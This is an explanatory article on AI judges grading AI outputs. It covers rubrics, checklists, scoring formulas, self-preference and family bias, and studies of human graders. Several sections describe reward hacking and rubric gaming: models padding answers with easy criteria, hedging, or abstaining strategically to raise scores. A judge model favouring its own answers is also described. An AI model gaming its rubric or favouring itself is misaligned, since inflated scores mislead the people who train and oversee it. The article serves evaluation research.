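# Rubric design and self-preference when AI models grade AI outputs

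## AI judges, rubrics and self-preference

An AI judge is a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that grades the outputs of language models. It receives a question, one or more answers and grading instructions, then returns a verdict, often with a written explanation. The answers may come from rival companies' models, a smaller model in the judge's own family, or the judge itself.

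Developers rely on AI judges mostly because people are slow and expensive. For *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) collected 13,760 gradings of medical answers and simulated consultations from eight models, a volume few teams could get from physicians. Much of this grading happens in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, or APEX-Agents, tests models on the work of bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers, and an AI judge checks the results against rubrics that professionals in those fields wrote. A rubric is a written scoring standard that lists what a good answer must contain or avoid, and each item in it is called a criterion.

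AI judges also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model writes answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and is trained to make highly rewarded answers more likely. Software can often check answers in mathematics or programming, but it can't check most medical advice, so an AI judge scores the advice instead. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small model this way. The model wrote sixteen answers to each prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini graded them, and the training algorithm pushed the model towards the answers that scored better than the rest.

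### One answer, graded four ways

Suppose a parent writes that a two-year-old has a temperature of 39°C and asks whether aspirin is safe. A model replies: "No. Aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome in children, which is rare but dangerous. Give children's paracetamol instead, at the dose on the label for his weight, and plenty to drink. He'll be fine in a day or two." The advice on aspirin is right, but the reply leaves out the warning signs that should send the parent to a doctor. It also promises a quick recovery, which nobody can be sure of from a message.

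In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees this reply next to a rival and picks the better one or declares a tie. Suppose the rival also rules out aspirin and recommends paracetamol, doesn't mention Reye's syndrome, but tells the parent to get help if the child is hard to wake or struggles to breathe. A sensible judge would probably choose the rival, but a judge might also choose whichever reply came first. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave judges pairs of very similar answers and then swapped the order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, and Claude-v1 only 24%. Careful evaluators therefore run every comparison in both orders and often count a reversal as a tie.

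In direct scoring, the judge sees one answer on its own and gives it a number. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) gave its human graders a five-point scale on which an answer scoring 4 may omit minor details, while one scoring 3 lacks critical ones. The fever reply gets a 4 if the judge considers the warning signs minor and a 3 if it considers them critical, but the number alone does not record that judgment. Another judge may also use the scale differently. Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores to change more than pairwise verdicts when the judge changes.

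Both formats usually produce a holistic grade, a single verdict on the whole answer. Analytic grading gives each criterion its own verdict and combines the verdicts by a fixed rule. The distinction comes from research on school assessment, and *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) applies it to the prompts that instruct AI judges.

One analytic format uses a few broad scales. Ansari and colleagues had their judges score each medical answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. The fever reply might get 4, 3, 1, 3 and 3, for a total of 14 out of 25 or a mean of 2.8. The 1 is for source quality, because the reply cites nothing. This breakdown is more informative than a single number, but the judge still has to make a judgment of degree on every scale, and a good overall impression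 can raise all five scores together, which psychologists call the halo effect.

A checklist breaks the grade down further, into questions with yes-or-no answers. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models, call such rubrics "atomic", since the judge decides whether a thing is present and never how much of it there is. Each criterion carries a weight. A negative criterion names a fault and costs points when the answer commits it. For the fever reply a checklist could look like this:

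| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says not to give the child aspirin | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Gives Reye's syndrome as the reason | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Suggests a suitable medicine, dosed by weight | +4 | Yes | 4 |
| Lists warning signs that call for a doctor | +4 | No | 0 |
| Promises that the child will recover | −4 | Yes | 0 |

The usual way to turn the verdicts into a score is a weighted sum. In the version that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out, an answer earns the weight of every positive criterion it meets and of every negative criterion it avoids, and the total is divided by the sum of all weights with their signs removed. Write w for a criterion's weight, and let g be 1 if the judge rules the criterion met and 0 if not:

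score = [ Σ w·g over positive criteria + Σ |w|·(1 − g) over negative criteria ] ÷ Σ |w| over all criteria

The fever reply earns 5 + 3 + 4 = 12 of 20 possible points, a score of 0.60. Without its last sentence, it would have earned 16 points, a score of 0.80.

The same reply can get a different score depending on how the rubric's designer weights and combines the verdicts. Subtracting the four penalty points and dividing by the sixteen positive points alone gives (12 − 4) ÷ 16 = 0.50. Gunjal and colleagues phrase faults positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", which gives the same arithmetic as the formula above. But they use different weights, with 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall. If the aspirin warning and the danger signs count as essential, the paracetamol as important and Reye's syndrome as optional,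 the same five verdicts yield 2.0 out of 3.9, or 0.51. Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the judge read the whole checklist and give a single score from 1 to 10, which leaves the weighting to the judge.

### Favouring one's own answer, with and without reason

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above others. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) uses "self" only to mean that the same underlying model wrote and graded the text, without implying that the model is self-aware.

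Self-preference bias is the part of a judge's preference for its own outputs that their quality does not justify. A strong model that beats a much weaker rival on every question is right to prefer its own answer every time, and *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) objects that early measurements would have labelled such a judge a narcissist. In *Play Favorites* (2025), Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues define a judge as biased if it systematically scores its own outputs above equally good outputs from other models. In one of their simulated examples, two answers both deserve 0.5, but the judge gives 0.65 to its own and 0.40 to the other.

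A model's preference for its own answers can be justified in some cases and unjustified in others. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had models compare their own solutions with other models' solutions on problems with known answers, and looked at the cases where exactly one solution was correct. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, when Qwen2.5-72B picked its own solution, that solution was correct about 97% of the time. Yet when its own solution was wrong and the other was right, it still picked its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because the model's own solution was seldom the wrong one.

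General leniency can look like bias too. A judge that overlooks missing warning signs equally in all answers, including its own, is lenient but doesn't favour itself. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) therefore compares how often a judge is too generous to itself with how often it is too generous to unrelated models. To say that a judge was too generous, researchers need an outside standard. They may use scores from human experts, a reference answer (an official or expert answer), automatic tests, or a judge panel, which combines the verdicts of several AI judges by vote or average. In the fever example, if a judge wrote the first reply and prefers it to the rival, its verdict could be checked against a paediatrician's. One such verdict proves little, so researchers look for a pattern over many questions.

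Judges can also show family preference, which is extra support for outputs from models of the same developer or lineage, as when a large model in Google's Gemma series grades a small one. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of openly available models, with no judge grading its own outputs. On average, candidates received 6.7 percentage points more support from the judge of their own family than from the others. Family boundaries are blurry, since developers often train models on the outputs of other developers' models, and Pombal and colleagues treat how to define relatedness as an open question.

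### How checklists came to look like a remedy

In 2023 Zheng and colleagues compared AI judges with human graders on 80 two-part questions that six models had answered. Leaving ties aside, GPT-4 agreed with the human experts on 85% of first-part verdicts, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. This result did much to make AI judging accepted. The researchers also borrowed the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology to describe a judge favouring its own answers. Compared with the human verdicts, GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate, and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher win rate. But both also favoured some other models, GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and there was little data, so the study could not establish whether the bias was real. A controlled test also looked hard, because rewriting an answer in another model's style tends to change its quality.

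Checklists were first adopted for reasons other than self-preference. Qin and colleagues split 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no questions, and their expert graders agreed with one another more often on these than on scores from 1 to 5, especially for the harder instructions. *Check-Eval* (2024) had a model write the checklist from the key points of a text. By 2025, checklists were used in large benchmarks such as HealthBench, which has 48,562 criteria for 5,000 medical conversations, and were beginning to be used for rewards in training. Pombal and colleagues explain why they also looked promising against self-preference. The judge doesn't have to compare its own text with a competitor's or calibrate a numeric scale. A yes-or-no question, such as whether a reply mentions Reye's syndrome, also seems to leave little room for favouritism.

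The argument is plausible, but in 2024 it was mostly untested, and one generous verdict can still inflate a score. If the judge that wrote the fever reply reads "He'll be fine in a day or two" as ordinary comfort and marks the negative criterion as not met, the score rises from 0.60 to 0.80. The first thing to test is whether grading against separate written criteria reduces a judge's favouritism towards itself and related models.

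The second question is whether a rigid list makes the answers cautious or invites gaming. Under the weighted sum above, a reply consisting only of "Please ask a pharmacist" scores 4 out of 20 for avoiding the false promise, though it gives the parent no information. A model in training could also learn to end every medical answer with "See a doctor if you are worried", which a careless judge might accept as a list of warning signs. That would be rubric gaming, where the score goes up but the answer does not improve in the way the rubric was meant to capture.

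### Why a few points matter

Leading models often score so close together that a small bias could reorder them. In early September 2026, the top three scores for corporate law on APEX-Agents were 67.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 67.4% for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 66.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5. According to Epoch AI's *apex agents*, the benchmark has 160 law tasks with around four pass-or-fail criteria each, or roughly 640 verdicts per model on a single run. First and second place are therefore about three verdicts apart, and first and third about nine.

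Measured biases can be larger than the gaps between closely ranked models. On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Awuni and colleagues measured a family effect of 6.7 points, while the median gap between neighbours in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a widely used chatbot ranking, was 1.09 points. They compare the two figures only for scale, since their experiment did not re-run that ranking.

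In training, a small bias in the judge's scores can do harm even if it doesn't change any ranking of models. The kind of algorithm that Gunjal and colleagues used compares answers to the same prompt, so a few undeserved points can make one answer score higher than the others, and training then moves the model towards it. If the judge doesn't penalise false reassurance, the next version of the model will offer more of it. When the judge and the model in training are the same or closely related, the judge's preferences feed back into the answers it grades next.

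## What theory predicts when a grade is split into criteria

A judge that grades an answer on ten criteria makes ten judgments instead of one. This can reduce favouritism if the judge's errors differ from one criterion to the next, because they partly cancel out, but not if the errors are all in the same direction. Similar reasoning about incentives predicts how a model will write once its rubric score becomes its reward.

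### Averaging removes noise but keeps favour

Suppose a judge scores an answer from 0 to 1 on each criterion, and write the score on criterion k as

score on criterion k = m + f + eₖ

Here m is the answer's true merit, f is the undeserved favour the judge shows the answer on every criterion, and eₖ is random noise, independent for each criterion and zero on average. Averaging over n criteria leaves m and f unchanged and divides the typical size of the noise by √n. With ten criteria, noise of 0.3 falls to 0.3 ÷ √10, or about 0.095, while a favour of 0.1 stays at 0.1.

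A longer list can therefore make favouritism more consistent. Take two equally good answers, one of them the judge's own, and let the noise follow a bell curve. The judge's own answer then comes out ahead this often:

| Criteria | Noise in the average | Favour | Own answer scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 59% |
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.10 | 77% |
| 40 | 0.047 | 0.10 | 93% |

A developer who sees the scores vary less as the rubric gains criteria could easily conclude that the judge has become fairer.

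The same algebra applies to the number of questions in a benchmark. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 AI judgments with generalizability theory, a branch of educational statistics that divides the variation in scores among candidates, questions, judges and their combinations. One component is a particular judge's taste for a particular system, which includes self-preference along with any other liking. More questions never shrink it. With one judge and unlimited questions, reliability can rise only to

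σ²(system) ÷ [σ²(system) + σ²(system × judge)]

On the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, with a pool of six current models as judges, this ceiling was 0.798, so the judges' particular tastes varied about a quarter as much as the systems' general quality. Five judges could reach a reliability of 0.8 with thirty questions, but a single judge could not reach it with any number of questions. When Anand asked judges which of two answers was better, the ceiling rose to 0.986, so how much judges' tastes vary depends on the grading format. That comparison used a single 0–5 score rather than a checklist and covered only eleven systems.

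Extra judges help only if their biases differ. If one judge in a panel of five gives an answer an undeserved 0.1, the panel's average rises by 0.02, but if all five belong to one model family and share that bias, the average rises by the full 0.1. Among five openly available judges, Anand found 2.17 times as much disagreement across families as within them.

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more hopeful result for yes-or-no criteria. It proves an upper limit on the chance that a weighted sum of criteria picks the worse of two answers. If the criteria's errors are independent, this limit falls exponentially as useful criteria are added. The proof requires every criterion to do better than a coin flip and its errors to average zero. Correlated errors weaken the result. If the errors of any two criteria have a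 correlation of 0.1, n equally good criteria are equivalent to n ÷ (1 + 0.1 × (n − 1)) independent ones. Twenty are then equivalent to about seven, and no number of criteria is equivalent to more than ten. A judge's bias towards one answer produces this kind of correlation when it affects every criterion.

Real verdicts fit the independence assumption rather badly. For *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade short science answers against ten-item checklists for which the correct verdicts were known. On the 180 answers with usable output, 4.72% of the verdicts were wrong, nearly all of them too generous. The judge accepted 10.4% of missing items and rejected 0.1% of those present. The errors also clustered; when Zhu simulated independent errors at the same rates, checklist items correlated with one another as strongly as in the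 real data in only 1.7% of the simulations. These errors show leniency, not self-preference, but they do share a direction. Criteria in the same prompt can also influence one another. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that the verdict on an unchanged answer shifts with the other criteria on the list, and *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured a halo effect in twelve AI judges.

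The equation also leaves out how a holistic judge weighs one thing against another. A judge that likes the fever reply can decide that the explanation of Reye's syndrome matters more than the missing warning signs. *JudgeProfile* (2026) gives an idea of how much such weighing can affect the result. Pairs of AI judges that agreed on every attribute on which both had a firm view, at least twenty per case, still chose different winners 14.5% of the time. Analytic grading combines the verdicts in a fixed sum, so it should remove any favour that enters through the weighing but keep any that enters through the verdicts.

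If the theoretical model is right, adding criteria of the same kind makes scores more repeatable but does not change the gap between the scores a judge gives its own answers and those it gives equally good answers from other AI models. If that gap shrank steadily as criteria were added, it would refute the theoretical model.

### Favour needs doubtful verdicts

A constant favour of 0.1 makes little sense for a yes-or-no criterion, where even a judge that adores the reply can't give it more than a yes. It's more realistic to suppose that the judge weighs the evidence and passes the criterion when the evidence clears some cutoff. Favour then adds a little to one side, which changes the verdict only in close cases. The expected gain is

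gain in score = share of doubtful criteria × rise in their pass rate

If a fifth of the criteria are doubtful and the grader's favour raises their pass rate from 50% to 70%, the score rises by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4 points out of 100. In the fever checklist, only the verdict on false reassurance is doubtful. It carries 4 of the 20 points, also a fifth, so the same favour adds an average of 4 points out of 100.

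Clearer criteria should therefore help by leaving fewer verdicts in doubt. If a rewrite halves the doubtful share to a tenth, the gain falls to 2 points. In this model, favouritism can add at most 10 points when a fifth of the criteria are doubtful, and only if the judge passes its own answer on every doubtful one. The largest shifts that Pombal and colleagues found on HealthBench would require either that extreme favouritism or a larger share of doubtful criteria.

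It is plausible that a large share of criteria are doubtful. In *Autorubric* (2026), two AI judges gave the same verdict on 78.5% of criteria for research reports. If they disagreed only because each was guessing on doubtful criteria, their guesses would still have matched half the time. The 21.5% of criteria they disagreed on would then be half of the doubtful ones, so about 43% of all the criteria would have been doubtful. The share could be much lower if the judges disagreed because one was stricter than the other.

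Doubt may also be concentrated in a few badly written criteria. In Zhu's experiment, 5 of the 130 criteria accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, compared with about three if errors had been spread evenly. Anand's MT-Bench results also support this. Replacing a generic 0–5 scale with the benchmark's own instructions, a 1–10 scale and reference answers for some questions cut the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 from 18 to 3. Because all of this changed at once, the whole improvement can't be attributed to the clearer standard.

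Research on self-preference offers more direct support, though it can be read in two ways. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites work by Roytburg and colleagues that attributes roughly 90% of measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty on hard questions. The judge may favour its own answers when it is unsure. But a judge that merely guesses will also pick its own wrong answer about half the time, which can be mistaken for favouritism. Clearer criteria would reduce both effects, so a fall in measured self-preference after rewriting the rubric would not show which explanation is right.

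Verdicts on clear cases are less fixed than the model assumes. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) switched four AI judges from a strict safety rubric to a lenient one. Depending on the judge, this changed 34% to 78% of verdicts on ambiguous cases and 30% to 68% of verdicts on clear ones. The result doesn't refute the model, because an explicit instruction is stronger than a hidden preference and a judge should follow it. But it suggests that a judge may still be swayed on cases people call clear.

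A decisive test would use criteria that software can check, such as a word limit. If AI judges overrate their own answers as much on those criteria as on matters of judgment, self-preference does not depend on doubt about whether an answer meets a criterion.

### Easy points can replace the important ones

So far only the judge's verdict has changed, but using the score as a reward also changes the model that writes the answers. In a weighted sum, points on one criterion can make up for missing points on another, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls compensation. In its medical example, a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care may earn no more than a reminder to drink water, although the decision takes clinical reasoning and the reminder is very easy for a language model to produce.

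Suppose a rubric for the fever question gives 5 points for judging correctly whether the child needs urgent care, and 2 points each for advice on fluids, rest, light clothing, regular temperature checks and keeping a note of doses. The writer has ten units of effort. Each piece of advice takes two units. Judging urgency correctly takes all ten, and half the effort gives half the chance of success. Spending all ten units on the advice earns 10 of the 15 points (67%), while spending them on judging urgency earns 5 (33%).

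A writer who wants points should ignore the decision, even though it has the largest weight in the rubric, because it earns 0.5 points per unit of effort and an easy item earns 1. The decision would earn more per unit of effort than an easy item only if its weight were above 10, which is more than the combined weight of the five easy items.

Economists worked out the corresponding problem for employees. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker who divides attention among tasks that the employer can't measure equally well. One of their cases was the proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the test and give up on curiosity and creative thinking. For a worker who doesn't mind risk and does some of both tasks, with no pay for the unmeasured one, the best rate of pay for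 the measured task is

rate = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on the unmeasured task. The fraction is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. If B₁ and B₂ are both 1 and an extra hour on test skills takes half an hour from everything else, the best rate is 0.5. If it takes a full hour, the best rate is zero. If more work on test skills leads to more of the other work, the fraction is negative and the best rate is above 1.

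In a model by Holmstrom and Milgrom, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail, and the job is worthless without some attention to detail. Any bonus for speed draws all the builder's attention to speed, so the best contract is a flat fee. This assumes that the builder will do some decent work without a bonus.

The parallel between employment and grading is closest for qualities that a rubric leaves out altogether. It is looser for the decision on urgency, which is in the rubric but earns few points for the effort it takes. A flat fee also has no useful equivalent in training, since a model learns nothing from getting the same reward for every answer. But Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that an employer can restrict competing activities instead of paying more for the neglected one, and a rubric can do something similar by making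 criteria count only as a group.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows how grouping criteria changes the incentive. In its example, a model meets an easy criterion 90% of the time and a hard one 20% of the time, with 5 points for each and independent outcomes. If the score is the sum of the points, raising either chance by ten percentage points adds 0.5 points to the expected score. If the model must meet both criteria to earn any of the 10 points, the same improvement adds 10 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.2 points on the easy criterion and 10 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 on the hard one. But a model that never meets all the criteria in a group earns nothing for getting closer.

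This is an example of Goodhart's law, which comes from the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 writing on British monetary policy. The law is usually stated as "a measure loses value once it becomes a target." Part of the loss comes from selection alone. Suppose the rubric score is quality plus an error, and the two are independent and vary equally. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then only 1 point better on average, because picking high scores also picks answers that the rubric overrates. Quality still rises under selection. It falls only if the writer moves effort away from what matters, as in the fever example. Advice about fluids may once have been a fair sign of a careful answer, but after enough training on the rubric, it mostly shows that the writer has learned to include it.

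The incentive shows up in the scores before any training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and regraded them using a weighted sum. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Models trained on such a sum drifted in the predicted direction.

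The argument assumes that the easy and hard criteria compete for something. A language model has no working hours to divide between them, but padding uses up the reader's attention, and each training step strengthens some habits more than others. If both kinds of criteria depend on the same skill, improving on one will also improve the other. The prediction fails if models trained on a weighted sum improve as fast on the hard, important criteria as on the easy ones, and if outside judges see the same improvement.

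### When leaving a claim out pays

Negative criteria are the obvious defence against padding and bluffing, but they create an incentive of their own. Suppose a claim earns v points when it is right and costs w when it is wrong, while leaving it out earns nothing. If its chance of being right is p, including it brings p × v − (1 − p) × w on average. That is positive only when

p > w ÷ (v + w)

If a correct claim earns v = 3 points and a wrong one loses w = 7, the threshold is a 0.7 chance of being right. A claim with a 60% chance loses 1 point on average, and one with an 80% chance gains 1, so the best-scoring strategy is to leave out some claims that are probably true. Awarding points for avoiding a fault, as in the formula of Mahmoud and colleagues, doesn't change this strategy, because a response earns those points whether it makes a correct claim or leaves the claim out.

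Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply this rule to factual questions. They propose telling a model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, with 1 point for a correct answer, none for "I don't know" and a penalty of t ÷ (1 − t) for a mistake. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and 0.9 gives 9. For 0.75 they print a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3. Some school and university entrance exams have used similar penalties. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) builds the rule into training and suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, which correspond to thresholds of 0.5 and 0.99. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) derives the same thresholds.

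The rule gives odd results at the extremes. If false claims lose no points, the threshold is zero and every guess is worth making. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance. If true claims gain no points, the threshold is 1. The fever checklist has this flaw because it takes away 4 points for promising recovery and gives none for justified reassurance, so a model scores best by never reassuring the parent, however mild the illness.

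A designer can lower the threshold by penalising silence as well. If leaving the claim out loses u points, the threshold becomes (w − u) ÷ (v + w), and with u = 2 it drops from 0.7 to 0.5. If a judge accepts "this may be a virus" as naming the cause but never counts it as a false claim, the hedge earns 3 points without risking the penalty, so a model's best strategy is to hedge everything.

A lenient judge weakens the penalty too. If it catches only half of the false claims and rewards the rest as true, a false claim loses 0.5 × 7 − 0.5 × 3 = 2 points on average, and the threshold falls from 0.7 to 0.4. A judge that is lenient only towards its own model family would therefore encourage bolder claims when used to train a related model than when used to train an unrelated one under the same rubric.

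The rule identifies the choice with the best expected score, but a model may not make that choice. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a scoring rule creates an incentive without ensuring that the model can accurately estimate its chance of being right. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested how twelve versions of small open models responded to stated thresholds. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Moon also describes a case study by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models did abstain more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, however, all four would have scored better by never answering.

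Training can teach a model the incentive even if the model is never shown the rule, but it can also make the model abstain too often. If every sampled answer to a prompt is an abstention, they all earn the same reward, and an algorithm that learns by comparing answers gets no signal from that prompt. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) develops a theory of such collapses. The cleanest test of the incentive's effect would train copies of one model under rubrics that differ only in the penalty. With v = 3, a penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 0.25 and a penalty of 7 puts it at 0.7. The prediction is wrong if both copies keep making claims that have a 50% chance of being right.

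## Evidence from human graders and students

People in schools and universities have graded against written criteria for decades. Most research on this practice measures whether graders agree with one another. A smaller part measures whether they favour particular students, which is closer to self-preference, and some studies look at how students write once they know the criteria.

### Rubrics and agreement among graders

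Teachers disagree widely about what mark a piece of work deserves. In 1912, Starch and Elliott had 142 teachers mark two English papers out of 100, and the marks ran from 60 to 97 on one paper and from 50 to 97 on the other. Almost a century later, Brimi repeated the exercise with teachers specially trained to assess writing, and their marks ran from 50 to 93. Teachers don't reliably agree with themselves either. When Eells (1930) had 61 teachers mark the same history and geography answers twice, eleven weeks apart, only about a quarter of them repeated their first mark on most answers. Jönsson and Balan (2018) review these studies in *Analytic or Holistic* and then test whether teachers agree more when they make smaller judgments.

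In one study, 24 teachers in Sweden graded texts by four twelve-year-olds who were learning English. Each pupil had written a biography, an argument about food waste, a piece on friendship and a text message. Thirteen teachers, chosen at random, received one assignment at a time over a semester, graded each text, and gave every pupil an overall grade at the end. The other eleven received all sixteen texts at once and gave only overall grades. Pairs of teachers in the first group agreed on a pupil's overall grade 66% of the time, compared with 46% in the second. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.60 in the first group and 0.41 in the second.

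Jönsson and Balan call the first method analytic, but the teachers split a semester's work into assignments rather than splitting each text into criteria. The experiment therefore supports the general idea that breaking up a large judgment helps people agree, but it doesn't test checklists.

The study is also very small. The percentages are averages over all pairs of teachers within a group. Each teacher in the holistic group belongs to 10 of its 55 pairs, so one unusual grader would affect 18% of the comparisons. With only four pupils to grade, the difference between 66% and 46% means that two teachers agreed, on average, on about 2.6 pupils instead of 1.8. The groups also differed in timing, since the analytic group had months to get to know the pupils' work. The result makes a gain in agreement plausible, but its size is unreliable.

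The teachers' written reasons are more informative. Jönsson and Balan counted 537 references to qualities in the pupils' writing, about 21 per teacher in the analytic group and 24 in the holistic group. About 40% concerned style. Teachers in the holistic group mentioned organisation more often, but otherwise the two groups gave much the same reasons. Both groups described one pupil's English as simple and understandable with some bad grammar, and another's as varied and well suited to the reader. The teachers ranked the pupils in nearly the same order, with average rank correlations of 0.97 and 0.94.

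So the teachers saw the same qualities and ranked the pupils alike, but disagreed about which letter grade the work deserved. Jönsson and Balan relate this to the education researcher Royce Sadler's distinction between noticing qualities in a piece of work and judging how much they are worth together. Much of the disagreement may come from the second step, where one teacher cares more about grammar or is stricter than another. If the grade is a fixed sum of points, the grader doesn't make that second judgment. The teachers' written reasons may be incomplete, though, because teachers know that somebody will read them and may mention only the reasons they consider legitimate. The explanations that AI judges write may also be incomplete.

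Research reviews give rubrics qualified support. Jonsson and Svingby (2007) examined 75 studies and concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially if they are analytic, topic-specific and accompanied by examples or training, but most of the assessments they reviewed fell short of the usual threshold for acceptable reliability. Brookhart and Chen (2015) were more favourable, but they also found that rubrics need clear, focused criteria and well-trained graders.

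Jonsson and Svingby added that a rubric does not make a judgment valid by itself. A valid grade reflects what it is supposed to reflect, whereas reliability only requires that graders agree. Five graders with the same prejudice can agree perfectly, so higher agreement is weak evidence that a rubric reduces favouritism.

Rezaei and Lovorn (2010), in *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing*, tested validity more directly. They wrote two answers to a social science question and told participants that a graduate student had written them. One answer had clean grammar and spelling but didn't fully address the question. The other addressed every part of the question but was full of language errors. Participants graded an answer with and without a rubric, and the errors influenced them more than the content did both times, even though the rubric had a criterion for content.

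### The halo effect

One explanation for such results is the halo effect, which the American psychologist Edward Thorndike described in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920). Thorndike studied ratings that army officers had given their men for physique, intelligence, leadership and character. The officers were supposed to judge each quality separately, but the ratings rose and fell together. Ratings for physique correlated at roughly 0.3 to 0.4 with ratings for the other three qualities, far more than Thorndike thought the qualities themselves could.

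Thorndike found the correlations too high and too even. Some qualities go together more than others, so honest ratings should produce a mixture of strong and weak correlations. He concluded that the officers formed a general opinion of each man and let it influence every rating.

Separate scales did not prevent this, which is a problem for analytic grading. A halo acts like the constant favour in the earlier equation, so averaging doesn't remove it.

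A high correlation between scores on different criteria is not enough to show a halo. Students who prepare well tend to argue and spell better, so their scores on both criteria should rise together. To show a halo, a researcher needs either an outside estimate of how closely the qualities are related or an experiment that changes only one of them. Rezaei and Lovorn's answers differed in both content and language, so a participant could have preferred the better-written one because they cared more about grammar. A better test would add spelling mistakes to an otherwise unchanged answer and check whether its content score fell. Only a halo or real difficulty in understanding the text could cause such a drop.

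The general impression may also come from what the grader knows about the student. Jönsson and Balan cite Malouff and Thorsteinsson's (2016) meta-analysis of experiments on grading bias. Graders gave the same work lower grades if they believed the student had done badly before, had a negative educational label or belonged to certain ethnic groups. They also gave lower grades to less attractive students.

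### Racial bias with a vague scale and a clear rubric

In 2020, David Quinn of the University of Southern California tested whether a clearer standard reduces this kind of favouritism, an experiment he describes in *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading* (Education Next). He had 1,549 American teachers read a short piece online, in a child's handwriting, about a second-grade boy's weekend. The text was the same for every teacher except for the name of the boy's brother, which was Dashawn in one version, to suggest a Black author, and Connor in the other, to suggest a white one.

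The teachers first rated the piece on a seven-point scale from "far below grade level" to "far above grade level", with no explanation of what second-graders should be able to do. On the next screen they rated it again with a four-level rubric. The lowest level was for writing that "fails to recount an event" and the highest for "a well-elaborated recount of an event".

| Teachers' rating | Connor version | Dashawn version |
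|---|---|---|
| At grade level or above, on the vague scale | about 35% | about 30% |
| Recounts an event with some detail or better, on the rubric | about 37% | about 37% |

The gap on the vague scale was 4.7 percentage points. With the rubric, it practically vanished.

Among studies of human graders, this result probably offers the most hope that a rubric will reduce self-preference. But the design leaves other explanations open. Teachers always used the rubric second, after they had already thought about the piece once. The rubric had four levels instead of seven, and Quinn could not rule out that this affected the amount of bias he detected. The rubric was also narrower. A teacher can believe that a child recounts events well and still consider his spelling below grade level, so the rubric may have left out the qualities that the bias affected.

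If half the teachers saw each version, the standard error of each gap is about 2.4 percentage points. The original gap is then only about twice its standard error, and the near-zero gap with the rubric is compatible with a bias of a few points in either direction. The study gives good reason to expect that a clear standard reduces bias, but it isn't enough to show that the bias disappears.

The rubric was also a single scale for a single quality, with a description of each level, rather than a checklist. If it reduced bias, that was probably because teachers could see what each level meant, since the grade wasn't split into parts. This fits the earlier prediction that clearer criteria reduce favouritism by leaving fewer verdicts in doubt.

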